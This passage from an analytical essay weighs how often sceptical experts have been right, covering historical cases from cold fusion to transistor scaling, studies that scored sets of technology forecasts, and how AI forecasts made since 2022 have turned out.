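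Celera, a company founded in 1998, tried it anyway. Weitzman (2001) reports in *The Celera paper* that the company sequenced the genome in nine months with 300 machines, but that it also combined its own data with the public project's. Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), in *On the Sequencing of the Human Genome*, argued that Celera had therefore not given the method a meaningful test. All three led the rival public project, but they were right that Celera had relied on the project's data. A fairer test came within the year. According to Powledge, in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age*, the public mouse genome project used the shotgun method to produce a better draft than the first human one, and by then the method had become conventional. The doubters were wrong about whole-genome shotgun sequencing in general, but they still have a case about the human genome, because the finished version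 of 2003 came mainly from the slower, mapped approach.

### Doubted and still not achieved

In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, using a palladium electrode. The jar gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Physicists objected that ordinary fusion producing that much heat would also have released enough neutrons to kill anyone in the room.

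Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and most failed. At a meeting of the American Physical Society that May, eight of nine leading speakers told reporters they considered the claim dead, and the ninth abstained. A US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence later that year. Google paid about 30 researchers to look again between 2015 and 2019, and they found no sign of cold fusion. The large majority formed within weeks and has so far been right about both the original experiment and the wider idea of cold fusion.

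Molecular assemblers are a harder case to judge. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by joining molecules in exactly the right positions. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that this could never work. He wrote that to control a chemical reaction, such a machine would need "fingers" to hold every atom near the reaction site, but that there is no room for so many fingers and atoms would stick to them.

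Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. Living cells already contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins one building block at a time. Smalley replied that ribosomes work in water and can only make things that survive in water, which rules out most of what engineers would want. The US National Research Council reviewed the argument in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems could eventually do.

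Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so Smalley is right so far. He could still be proved wrong, since the opponents of continental drift also seemed right for 50 years. Most chemists probably agreed with Smalley, but nobody surveyed them.

### Wrong about the pace

Experts have also been too hopeful. In magnetic fusion, magnets hold hydrogen gas at more than 100 million degrees so that its nuclei fuse and release energy. Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, but withdrew the claim within months. Seventy years after Bhabha's prediction, no fusion plant sells electricity. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion experiment than it had fired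 into the fuel, but it used lasers instead of magnets.

Fusion forecasts often depended on money. In 1976, American planners compared several budgets and expected a demonstration reactor by about 1990 with an all-out effort, but never with a low, flat budget. Congress did not pay for anything like the all-out effort. Dario Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" similarly depends on scaling laws holding. The fusion forecasts came from people who ran the programmes, and it is unclear how many physicists shared their optimism.

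Computer chips have had the opposite history. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Engineers have been forecasting the end of the trend for decades, usually for good reasons. In the 1980s many thought that manufacturers could not use light to print features smaller than about a thousandth of a millimetre. Manufacturers got past that limit by switching to light of shorter wavelengths.

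One of the obstacles did make processor speeds level off, in about 2005. Until then, smaller transistors also needed less voltage, so manufacturers could run them faster without overheating the chip. Then the voltage stopped falling. The number of transistors kept growing, from 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 104 billion in each of the two chips in Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024, doubling every 25 months on average.

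Predictions that progress in computer chips would stall are the closest parallel to a forecast that current AI methods will stall. The pessimists often identified real limits of particular techniques, but they underestimated how much effort the industry would put into replacing those techniques. They were probably never a majority. From the 1990s, industry experts published joint roadmaps that marked in red the steps nobody yet knew how to take, but still planned on taking them.

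| Case | Evidence of a majority | Method as it then stood | Wider line of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1901–1903: doubted | One famous outsider; too thin | Wrong | Wrong |
| Energy from the atom, 1933: doubted | Several leading physicists; probable majority | Right | Wrong |
| Continental drift, 1912–1960s: rejected | Strong, at least in the United States | Right about Wegener's mechanism | Wrong |
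| Whole-genome shotgun, 1997: doubted | Rejection by established researchers; probable majority | Wrong, but arguable | Wrong |
| Cold fusion, 1989: rejected | Strong | Right | Right so far |
| Molecular assemblers, 2001–2003: doubted | Prominent chemists; too thin | Right so far | Right so far |
| Magnetic fusion, 1950s: expected soon | Programme leaders; too thin | Wrong | Open |
| Transistor scaling, 1980s onwards: end expected soon | Recurring voices; industry roadmaps point the other way | Wrong, but arguable | Wrong |

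### Why famous cases mislead

In the right-hand column of that table, experts who dismissed a line of research were usually wrong. These cases may not be typical, because most of them, like the AI ones, are famous for their surprising outcomes. Cold fusion is an exception, because it was front-page news for weeks before it failed.

A made-up example shows how badly such selection can distort the record. Suppose that experts dismiss 1,000 methods and that 50 of them succeed anyway, so the experts are right 95% of the time. Suppose too that historians write about half of the surprising successes but only one in 50 of the failures:

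- mistaken dismissals that people remember: 50 × 0.5 = 25
- correct dismissals that people remember: 950 × 0.02 = 19

Of the 44 dismissals in the history books, 57% were mistakes, even though only 5% of all the dismissals were.

People also choose examples to fit their point. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of anecdotes. Writers who think it feasible list old predictions that look prescient, and writers who think it hopeless list embarrassing ones. People do the same when they argue about AI, with one side citing Rutherford and the other citing fusion power.

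The way to avoid this problem is to score every forecast in a set recorded in advance, including the forgotten ones.

### Studies that scored whole sets of forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from a range of scientific fields rate each one on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for a baffling one. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. The experts gave better ratings to direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business than to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

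About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that they had probably expected 90 to 95% to come true, which would make them very overconfident. He also points out that nobody asked other experts about the list in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45% was a good score.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than 50% in every other field. According to Albright, this was because computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

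Older forecasts did about as well overall. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay as they were proved no more accurate than predictions of change, so these results give no reason to think doubt about change is safer.

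In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) assessed about 300 forecasts that each named a year. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of that year, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39% were successful, compared with only 14% of longer ones.

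Under this rule, a 2026 forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 succeeds if AGI arrives between about 2043 and 2057. A forecast for the end of 2028, also made in 2026, has to be right to within about seven months.

Fye and colleagues found that expert judgement was best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. So a survey's median date of 2050 could easily be wrong by a decade or more, and planners could have less time than it suggests.

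Carie Mullins, one of the study's authors, later ran a larger one that covered other subjects as well as technology. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. By the same 30% rule, 35% succeeded. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time and expert judgement 16%. This gap is weak evidence against experts, because all 61 of the expert forecasts came from a single study published in 1964, and many of the trend forecasts were about the growth of cities, which is easier to predict than inventions. Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no decline in accuracy beyond ten years, perhaps because the rule gives longer forecasts more room for error.

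The most favourable results come from military forecasting. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), so each prediction had four to ten judges. A technology counted if anyone in the world had a tested system, had put one on sale or was using one experimentally by 2020. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, networks and other information technology averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

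Most of the difference between the average of 0.76 and the success rate of 14% probably comes from the scoring. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a certain kind of drone would exist by 2020, and an army had it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks. Under the 30% rule it would fail, because the drone had to appear between about 2013 and 2027. Experts can therefore be good at predicting which technologies will arrive but poor at predicting when.

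All these studies have a gap that matters for the AI dispute, because they mostly score predictions that something *will* happen. Only a handful of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements predict that something won't. The studies also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation of their work, since missing a critical technology is as serious as wrongly expecting one. The scores do imply that somebody who had doubted every item on Kahn and Wiener's list would have been right about 55% of the time overall, but only about 20% of the time on computers and communication.

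Energy costs provide a more direct test because experts gave ranges for something that could later be measured. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from interviews and surveys of experts between 2007 and 2016. Others came from simple models that extended past cost trends, based on either time or the amount of the technology installed. Each forecast gave a range meant to contain the true cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges were much more likely to contain it than the experts' were, and the models' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies.

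Both methods were too pessimistic, with costs falling faster than the central forecasts in five of the six cases. The error was very large for solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) found in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that solar costs had fallen by 15% a year, while published projections had averaged 2.6% a year and none had reached 6%. Over ten years, a fall of 15% a year cuts the cost by 80%, and a fall of 2.6% a year cuts it by 23%. Wind power costs had also fallen below experts' 2015 forecasts within five years, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

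Six technologies over at most ten years are a small sample, and they are related to each other. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, a research centre involved in the work, quotes the researchers warning against concluding that models beat experts in general. The finding still bears on AI because these technologies, like AI, were improving at a steady, measurable rate when experts judged them. It supports people who extend trends, as Amodei does with scaling laws. The weakness of the comparison is that nobody knows how low a model's prediction error must go before the model amounts to AGI, whereas everyone knew what a cheap solar panel would be good for.

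Experts do better when asked about a technology's characteristics than about its future. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customers need it tailored. Researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. In tests on solar and wind power, 83 to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. By analogy, planners should trust AI researchers more on what present systems lack, such as the ability to learn on the job, than on whether or when someone will build it.

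### A base rate

To get a base rate for sceptical experts, meaning how often they have been right in comparable past cases, a planner can count the AI cases and the cases from other sciences together. The count should include only doubts, because the 76% figure measures doubt. That excludes magnetic fusion, symbolic AI and expert systems, where the experts or their backers were too hopeful. The count also leaves out the two AI disputes that are still open.

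Of the 12 doubts we can now judge about methods as they stood at the time, 8 (67%) were right. The doubters were right about rule-based translation, the speech recognisers of 1969, single-layer neural networks, the AI programs of 1973, bombarding atoms with protons, Wegener's mechanism for continental drift, cold fusion and (so far) molecular assemblers. They were wrong about neural networks in the 2000s, powered flight, whole-genome shotgun sequencing and transistor scaling.

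With only 12 cases, the true rate could easily be quite different from 67%. A beta distribution expresses this uncertainty. Call the true rate *p*, and suppose that before looking at any cases, the planner considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a uniform prior. If *p* is the chance of each doubt being right, the chance of getting 8 right and 4 wrong is proportional to

p⁸ × (1 − p)⁴

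This expression is largest at *p* = 0.67 and falls away on both sides. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, it is the beta distribution with parameters 9 and 5. For *s* right out of *n*, its mean is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) = 9 ÷ 14 ≈ 64%

and 90% of the probability lies between 43% and 83%.

Several of the 12 verdicts are debatable. A critic who favours the sceptics could count shotgun sequencing as a correct doubt, since the finished human genome came mainly from the mapped approach, and transistor scaling too, since the old techniques did run out. A critic on the other side could point out that geologists rejected drift itself as well as Wegener's mechanism, and that physicists already had neutrons and uranium when Rutherford gave his speech. It also makes sense to count only the five cases where a majority probably existed: single-layer networks, atomic energy, continental drift, shotgun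 sequencing and cold fusion.

| What is counted | Doubters right | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method as it stood, all 12 cases | 8 of 12 | 64% | 43% to 83% |
| Shotgun sequencing and transistors recoded as right | 10 of 12 | 79% | 59% to 93% |
| Drift and atomic energy recoded as wrong | 6 of 12 | 50% | 29% to 71% |
| Method as it stood, probable majorities only | 4 of 5 | 71% | 42% to 94% |
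| Wider line of work, all settled cases | 2 of 11 | 23% | 7% to 44% |
| Wider line of work, probable majorities only | 1 of 5 | 29% | 6% to 58% |

The count for the wider line has 11 cases because the machine translation panel left that question open. The two correct dismissals were those of cold fusion and assemblers.

Changing two verdicts moves the mean by about 15 percentage points, so the difference between a rate of 64% and one of 68% is too small to matter. The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula treats the cases as independent even though John Pierce was behind two of them. A planner can reasonably say that experts who doubt a method in its current form are right between half and four fifths of the time.

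The figures for the wider line need a large correction, because the list consists of cases that people remember. If historians are ten times as likely to write about a mistaken dismissal as about a correct one, the planner should multiply the odds that the experts were right by ten. That would raise the mean from 23% (odds of 3 to 10) to 75% (30 to 10). Nobody knows whether ten is the correct figure, so a planner can't tell from this record whether experts who dismiss a whole line of research are usually right or wrong. The rate for methods is probably too low for the same reason, since most of the missing cases are failures that experts saw coming.

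Other considerations suggest a lower rate for AI. The forgotten failures were mostly ideas with little funding and no progress to show, whereas current AI methods have hundreds of billions of dollars behind them and have been improving quickly by almost every measure. Doubters had a poor record on technologies like that, including transistors and solar power, although expert systems, which were also well funded and growing fast, are a counterexample. A planner could reasonably start from about two in three and either lower it slightly or leave it unchanged.

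Mistaken doubts also differ in how long they last. Geologists' doubts about continental drift lasted about 50 years. Newcomb's doubts about flight lasted two years, the case against shotgun sequencing about five, and Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" nine. In the last three cases, anyone who trusted the doubters and needed ten years to prepare would have been too late.

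## How forecasts made since 2022 have turned out

Since 2022, hundreds of people have made forecasts of what AI would achieve by a given date, and enough of those dates have passed to see who was right. Because these forecasts were recorded in advance, they avoid the selection problem of the famous historical cases. But most cover only a few years, and nearly all that have resolved are about test scores, mathematics or revenue, not AGI.

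### The 2022 tournament

In summer 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast progress in AI and climate technology and the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

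| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave a result measures how strongly it favours one group over the other. The July 2025 Olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four benchmarks gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the four results were independent. All four happened because language models got better at written problems faster than people expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

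Across the tournament's resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts are more optimistic than outsiders about the technology they work on, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

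An earlier contest produced a similar ranking. From 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters working through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

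Superforecasters may since have learned from this. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Both groups were still cautious about the months ahead, expecting the longest task AI could complete at that success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. METR's three-hour result for Mythos came out three days before the survey closed.

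### What AI researchers expected

The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the answers from 2016 and 2022 against what had happened by early 2023. The 2016 answers were surprisingly good. Of the milestones he could score, six came earlier than the median forecast and six later.

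The 2022 answers to the same questions were much less accurate. Nine milestones had been reached, all before the median forecast date. Researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. In 2022, researchers expected a program to beat poker champions in 2027, but one had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT met five of the milestones within four months of the survey, although the typical forecasts for them were between four and ten years.

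Scoring a survey this soon is unfair in one respect, because events by 2023 can show that a forecast of 2027 was too late but not that it was too early. Luck still does not explain the result, since no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early if the researchers had been well calibrated. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable, and choose roughly the same one each time they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later.

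The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). One question was about AI solving a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median researcher expected this in about 2054. AI solved one 21 months after the survey, in September 2026, when OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time.

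The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who produced it with Claude, released 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted every step.

The researchers' forecast of about 30 years fits the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. This is another reason to distrust the same research community's dates for human-level AI, whether early or late.

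Almost everyone else failed to predict it too. Todd, who expected fast progress, had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Even after the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The median expert on the institute's panel did somewhat better in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)).

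Working inside an AI laboratory did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. On 1 September, OpenAI set its new model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems, with up to 10,000 copies running at once. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." By contrast, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records Hassabis saying in January 2025 that his laboratory was close to solving one. OpenAI solved one first, but he was roughly right about the timing.

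### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Nearly everyone in Todd's review predicted slower AI progress than occurred, except company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, followed by AI experts. Todd's own forecasts were above average but still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. By September 2026 the score was 94%.

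Todd gives two reasons for his errors that probably apply to other people's errors too. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he could not tell whether that would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains on hard benchmarks. A score that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled, and three more doublings would take it to 32%.

He isn't a neutral judge, because in March 2025 he published an argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and a finding that everyone underestimated the pace of progress makes that argument look stronger. But most of the forecasts he scores include numbers and dates, and he reports his own misses.

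The best evidence against a general rule that forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress comes from people who already expected it to be fast. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey asking them to forecast AI's results for 2025. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, helped to analyse the responses. Most respondents had found the survey through a newsletter about AI's future, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

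| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was somewhat too high and two were too low. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, an earlier review of the same survey, found that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below the 24% o3 scored immediately.

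Even this group underestimated revenue by nearly half. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting about 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality, and at 75% it takes 16. Progress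 on software benchmarks was slower than they had predicted, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher. On these measures the scenario, which many people dismissed as science fiction, was more accurate than most expert forecasts, but anyone who planned by its dates would have been early.

Leaders of AI companies have missed by more than Todd's summary suggests. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that follows well-known predictions, had settled five by September and marked four as wrong. Three of those came from company leaders:

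- Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year.
- Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The website picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so four misses out of five is weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general. It is also debatable whether Altman's prediction missed. Lifland and Kokotajlo called a passage in their scenario in which AI systems functioned more like employees in 2025 "fairly accurate", citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding agent. Musk's prediction is harder to defend.

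To correct for leaders' optimism, Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to eighteen months. Nobody has tested whether the same correction applies to longer forecasts, but if it did, Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years would become two to nine years.

### Two announcements of a wall

Forecasts of test scores bear only indirectly on whether current methods will stall. People have also predicted a stall more or less outright, and such predictions have twice received a lot of attention.

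In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that bigger networks would still be unreliable and make things up. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, compared with 70% for the model before it. The essay's title was badly wrong as a forecast that progress was about to stop. Marcus's argument about reliability has held up better, since GPT-4 and its successors do invent facts.

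The second prediction of a wall was better supported because the doubts came from inside the industry. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had championed scaling, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. Altman replied on social media that there was no wall.

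OpenAI released the disappointing model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. A year later, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had since carried out a substantially larger training run, though they called this guess extremely uncertain. So the reports were probably right that simply making the text predictor bigger had become less attractive.

Progress did not slow down, however. On 20 December 2024, about six weeks after the first reports of a wall, OpenAI announced o3, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Its FrontierMath score beat a year-ahead forecast on the day it was announced. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first model of this kind, in September, so when journalists reported the wall, customers were already using the technique that got past it.

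### Whether reasoning models were a new method

Both sides count this episode as a victory. Each has a reasonable argument, because they disagree about what the sceptics had predicted.

On one view, current methods kept working. A reasoning model is the same kind of neural network as GPT-4 and starts with the same training on text. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and OpenAI had already used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. The change was in how much of it developers used and on which problems. The improvements also came from using more computation, as advocates of scaling had recommended. In an article of March 2025, Todd named four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra thinking time and the software that turns models into agents. He predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

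The sceptics answer that they doubted one particular method, scaling up text prediction, and that this method did run into trouble. François Chollet, a researcher and longtime critic of language models, designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI to test whether a system can handle unfamiliar problems. GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, solved about 5% of them, and o3 solved about 76%. Chollet was impressed, and he wrote that nobody could have got this result by applying more computation to GPT-4, because it took new ideas. If he is right, the people who said in 2022 that scaling up text prediction would not be enough were correct.

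They also have a fair complaint about how their opponents judge these predictions. If every successful addition to a neural network counts as "current methods", then whoever eventually builds AGI will have used current methods by definition. But sceptics can make their own prediction just as impossible to disprove by calling each success a new idea after it works. Neither prediction means much unless the person making it lists beforehand which techniques count as current.

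Whether experts were right to doubt current methods depends on which year's methods they meant. The methods of 2022 consisted mainly of text prediction, with some tuning on human ratings. Experts who called those methods insufficient were probably right, since the laboratories themselves went on to change them. The methods of 2026 include large-scale reinforcement learning and long reasoning before answering. Doubts about these newer methods are a separate forecast that only later results can settle. The 76% of AAAI survey respondents who doubted current methods could have meant either set.

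For planning, the time a new technique takes to arrive matters more than who gets the credit. After *Perceptrons*, the wait was 17 years. In 2024 there was no wait, because OpenAI had developed the next technique before the gains from the old one faded. It was true that a new idea was needed, but anyone who concluded that AI progress would be slow for a while would have planned wrongly.

Quick progress on reasoning does not guarantee that other obstacles will be overcome as quickly. Laboratories could train models to reason with tools they already had, by setting problems in mathematics and programming and checking the answers automatically. Learning on the job may be harder to train this way. In 2025 Vox contrasted Chollet with Dwarkesh Patel, two well-informed people who had reached opposite conclusions about the pace of progress. Patel saw no easy way to give models the ability to learn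 on the job. He has since moved to much earlier dates, but fixed parameters remain an obstacle.

### Why benchmarks test the AGI claim only in part

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, a benchmark for AI research, uses tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas a real research project can involve millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. Developers also try to raise scores on specific benchmarks, and some people do this for SWE-bench as their job.

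Current training methods add to the problem. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for most benchmark questions. Models should therefore improve faster on benchmarks than on work that can't be graded automatically, such as managing a team or deciding what a company should build. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

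Benchmarks deserve some weight, because success on them has carried over to research, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the results. Todd had thought that a model might do well on FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, and still lack the insight to discover anything new. This was a reasonable doubt, but it proved wrong in October 2026, when OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once.

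According to Todd, AI had not had a large effect on total output or employment by October 2026. He and most other forecasters had expected this, so it isn't evidence against their forecasts, but we would see the same result if AI were good at tests and only moderately useful. Patel has suggested that models are becoming impressive as fast as optimists predict, but that their usefulness is growing at the slower rate pessimists predict.

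Revenue is the main evidence on the other side, because customers do not usually pay for a model just because it scores well on tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. That is less than 0.1% of world output, so revenue can grow very fast for a year or two before it shows up in national statistics. Small effects on output are therefore weak evidence that a stall is coming.

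A good record of forecasting benchmarks also doesn't show who is right about AGI. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about how fast they will rise. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how much long-term danger they saw from AI or anything else.

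Direct forecasts of AGI are mostly unresolved, and those that do resolve may depend on what somebody says. In 2025 the journalist Kevin Roose predicted that at least one company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 (*2025 in AI predictions*). Brockman's remarks in September arguably fulfilled that prediction, whether or not he was right about AGI. A somewhat better question, from the 2022 tournament, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

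## How to combine the two groups into one probability

Most safety planners can't work out for themselves whether current methods will reach AGI, so they have to judge the people who disagree about it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares a layperson facing two rival experts to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror can still find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson in a similar way:

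- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Judging the experts

Laypeople can confirm that a model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, but not whether keeping notes is a good enough substitute for learning. For claims that laypeople can't check, Goldman suggests watching whether each side can answer the other's points, though he warns that a practised debater can look better informed than they are. On this test the two sides are nearly even. The sceptics have little answer to the steady growth in the length of the tasks that models complete, and the insiders have not shown how a model will learn on the job.

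Credentials help even less. According to Goldman, a credential means that established authorities think someone has mastered the methods they consider fundamental. That helps when choosing a dentist, but AI researchers disagree about which methods are fundamental. Both sides also have plenty of credentials. LeCun shared a Turing Award and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize.

Financial interests can distort conclusions a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Insiders have more money at stake than academics, so planners should discount insiders' forecasts somewhat. But academics have biases too, and nobody has measured how biased either group is.

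Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because some questions that only experts can answer today will be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, anyone can now check who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem by 2026. Insiders have the better recent record, but nearly all of it concerns short-term questions.

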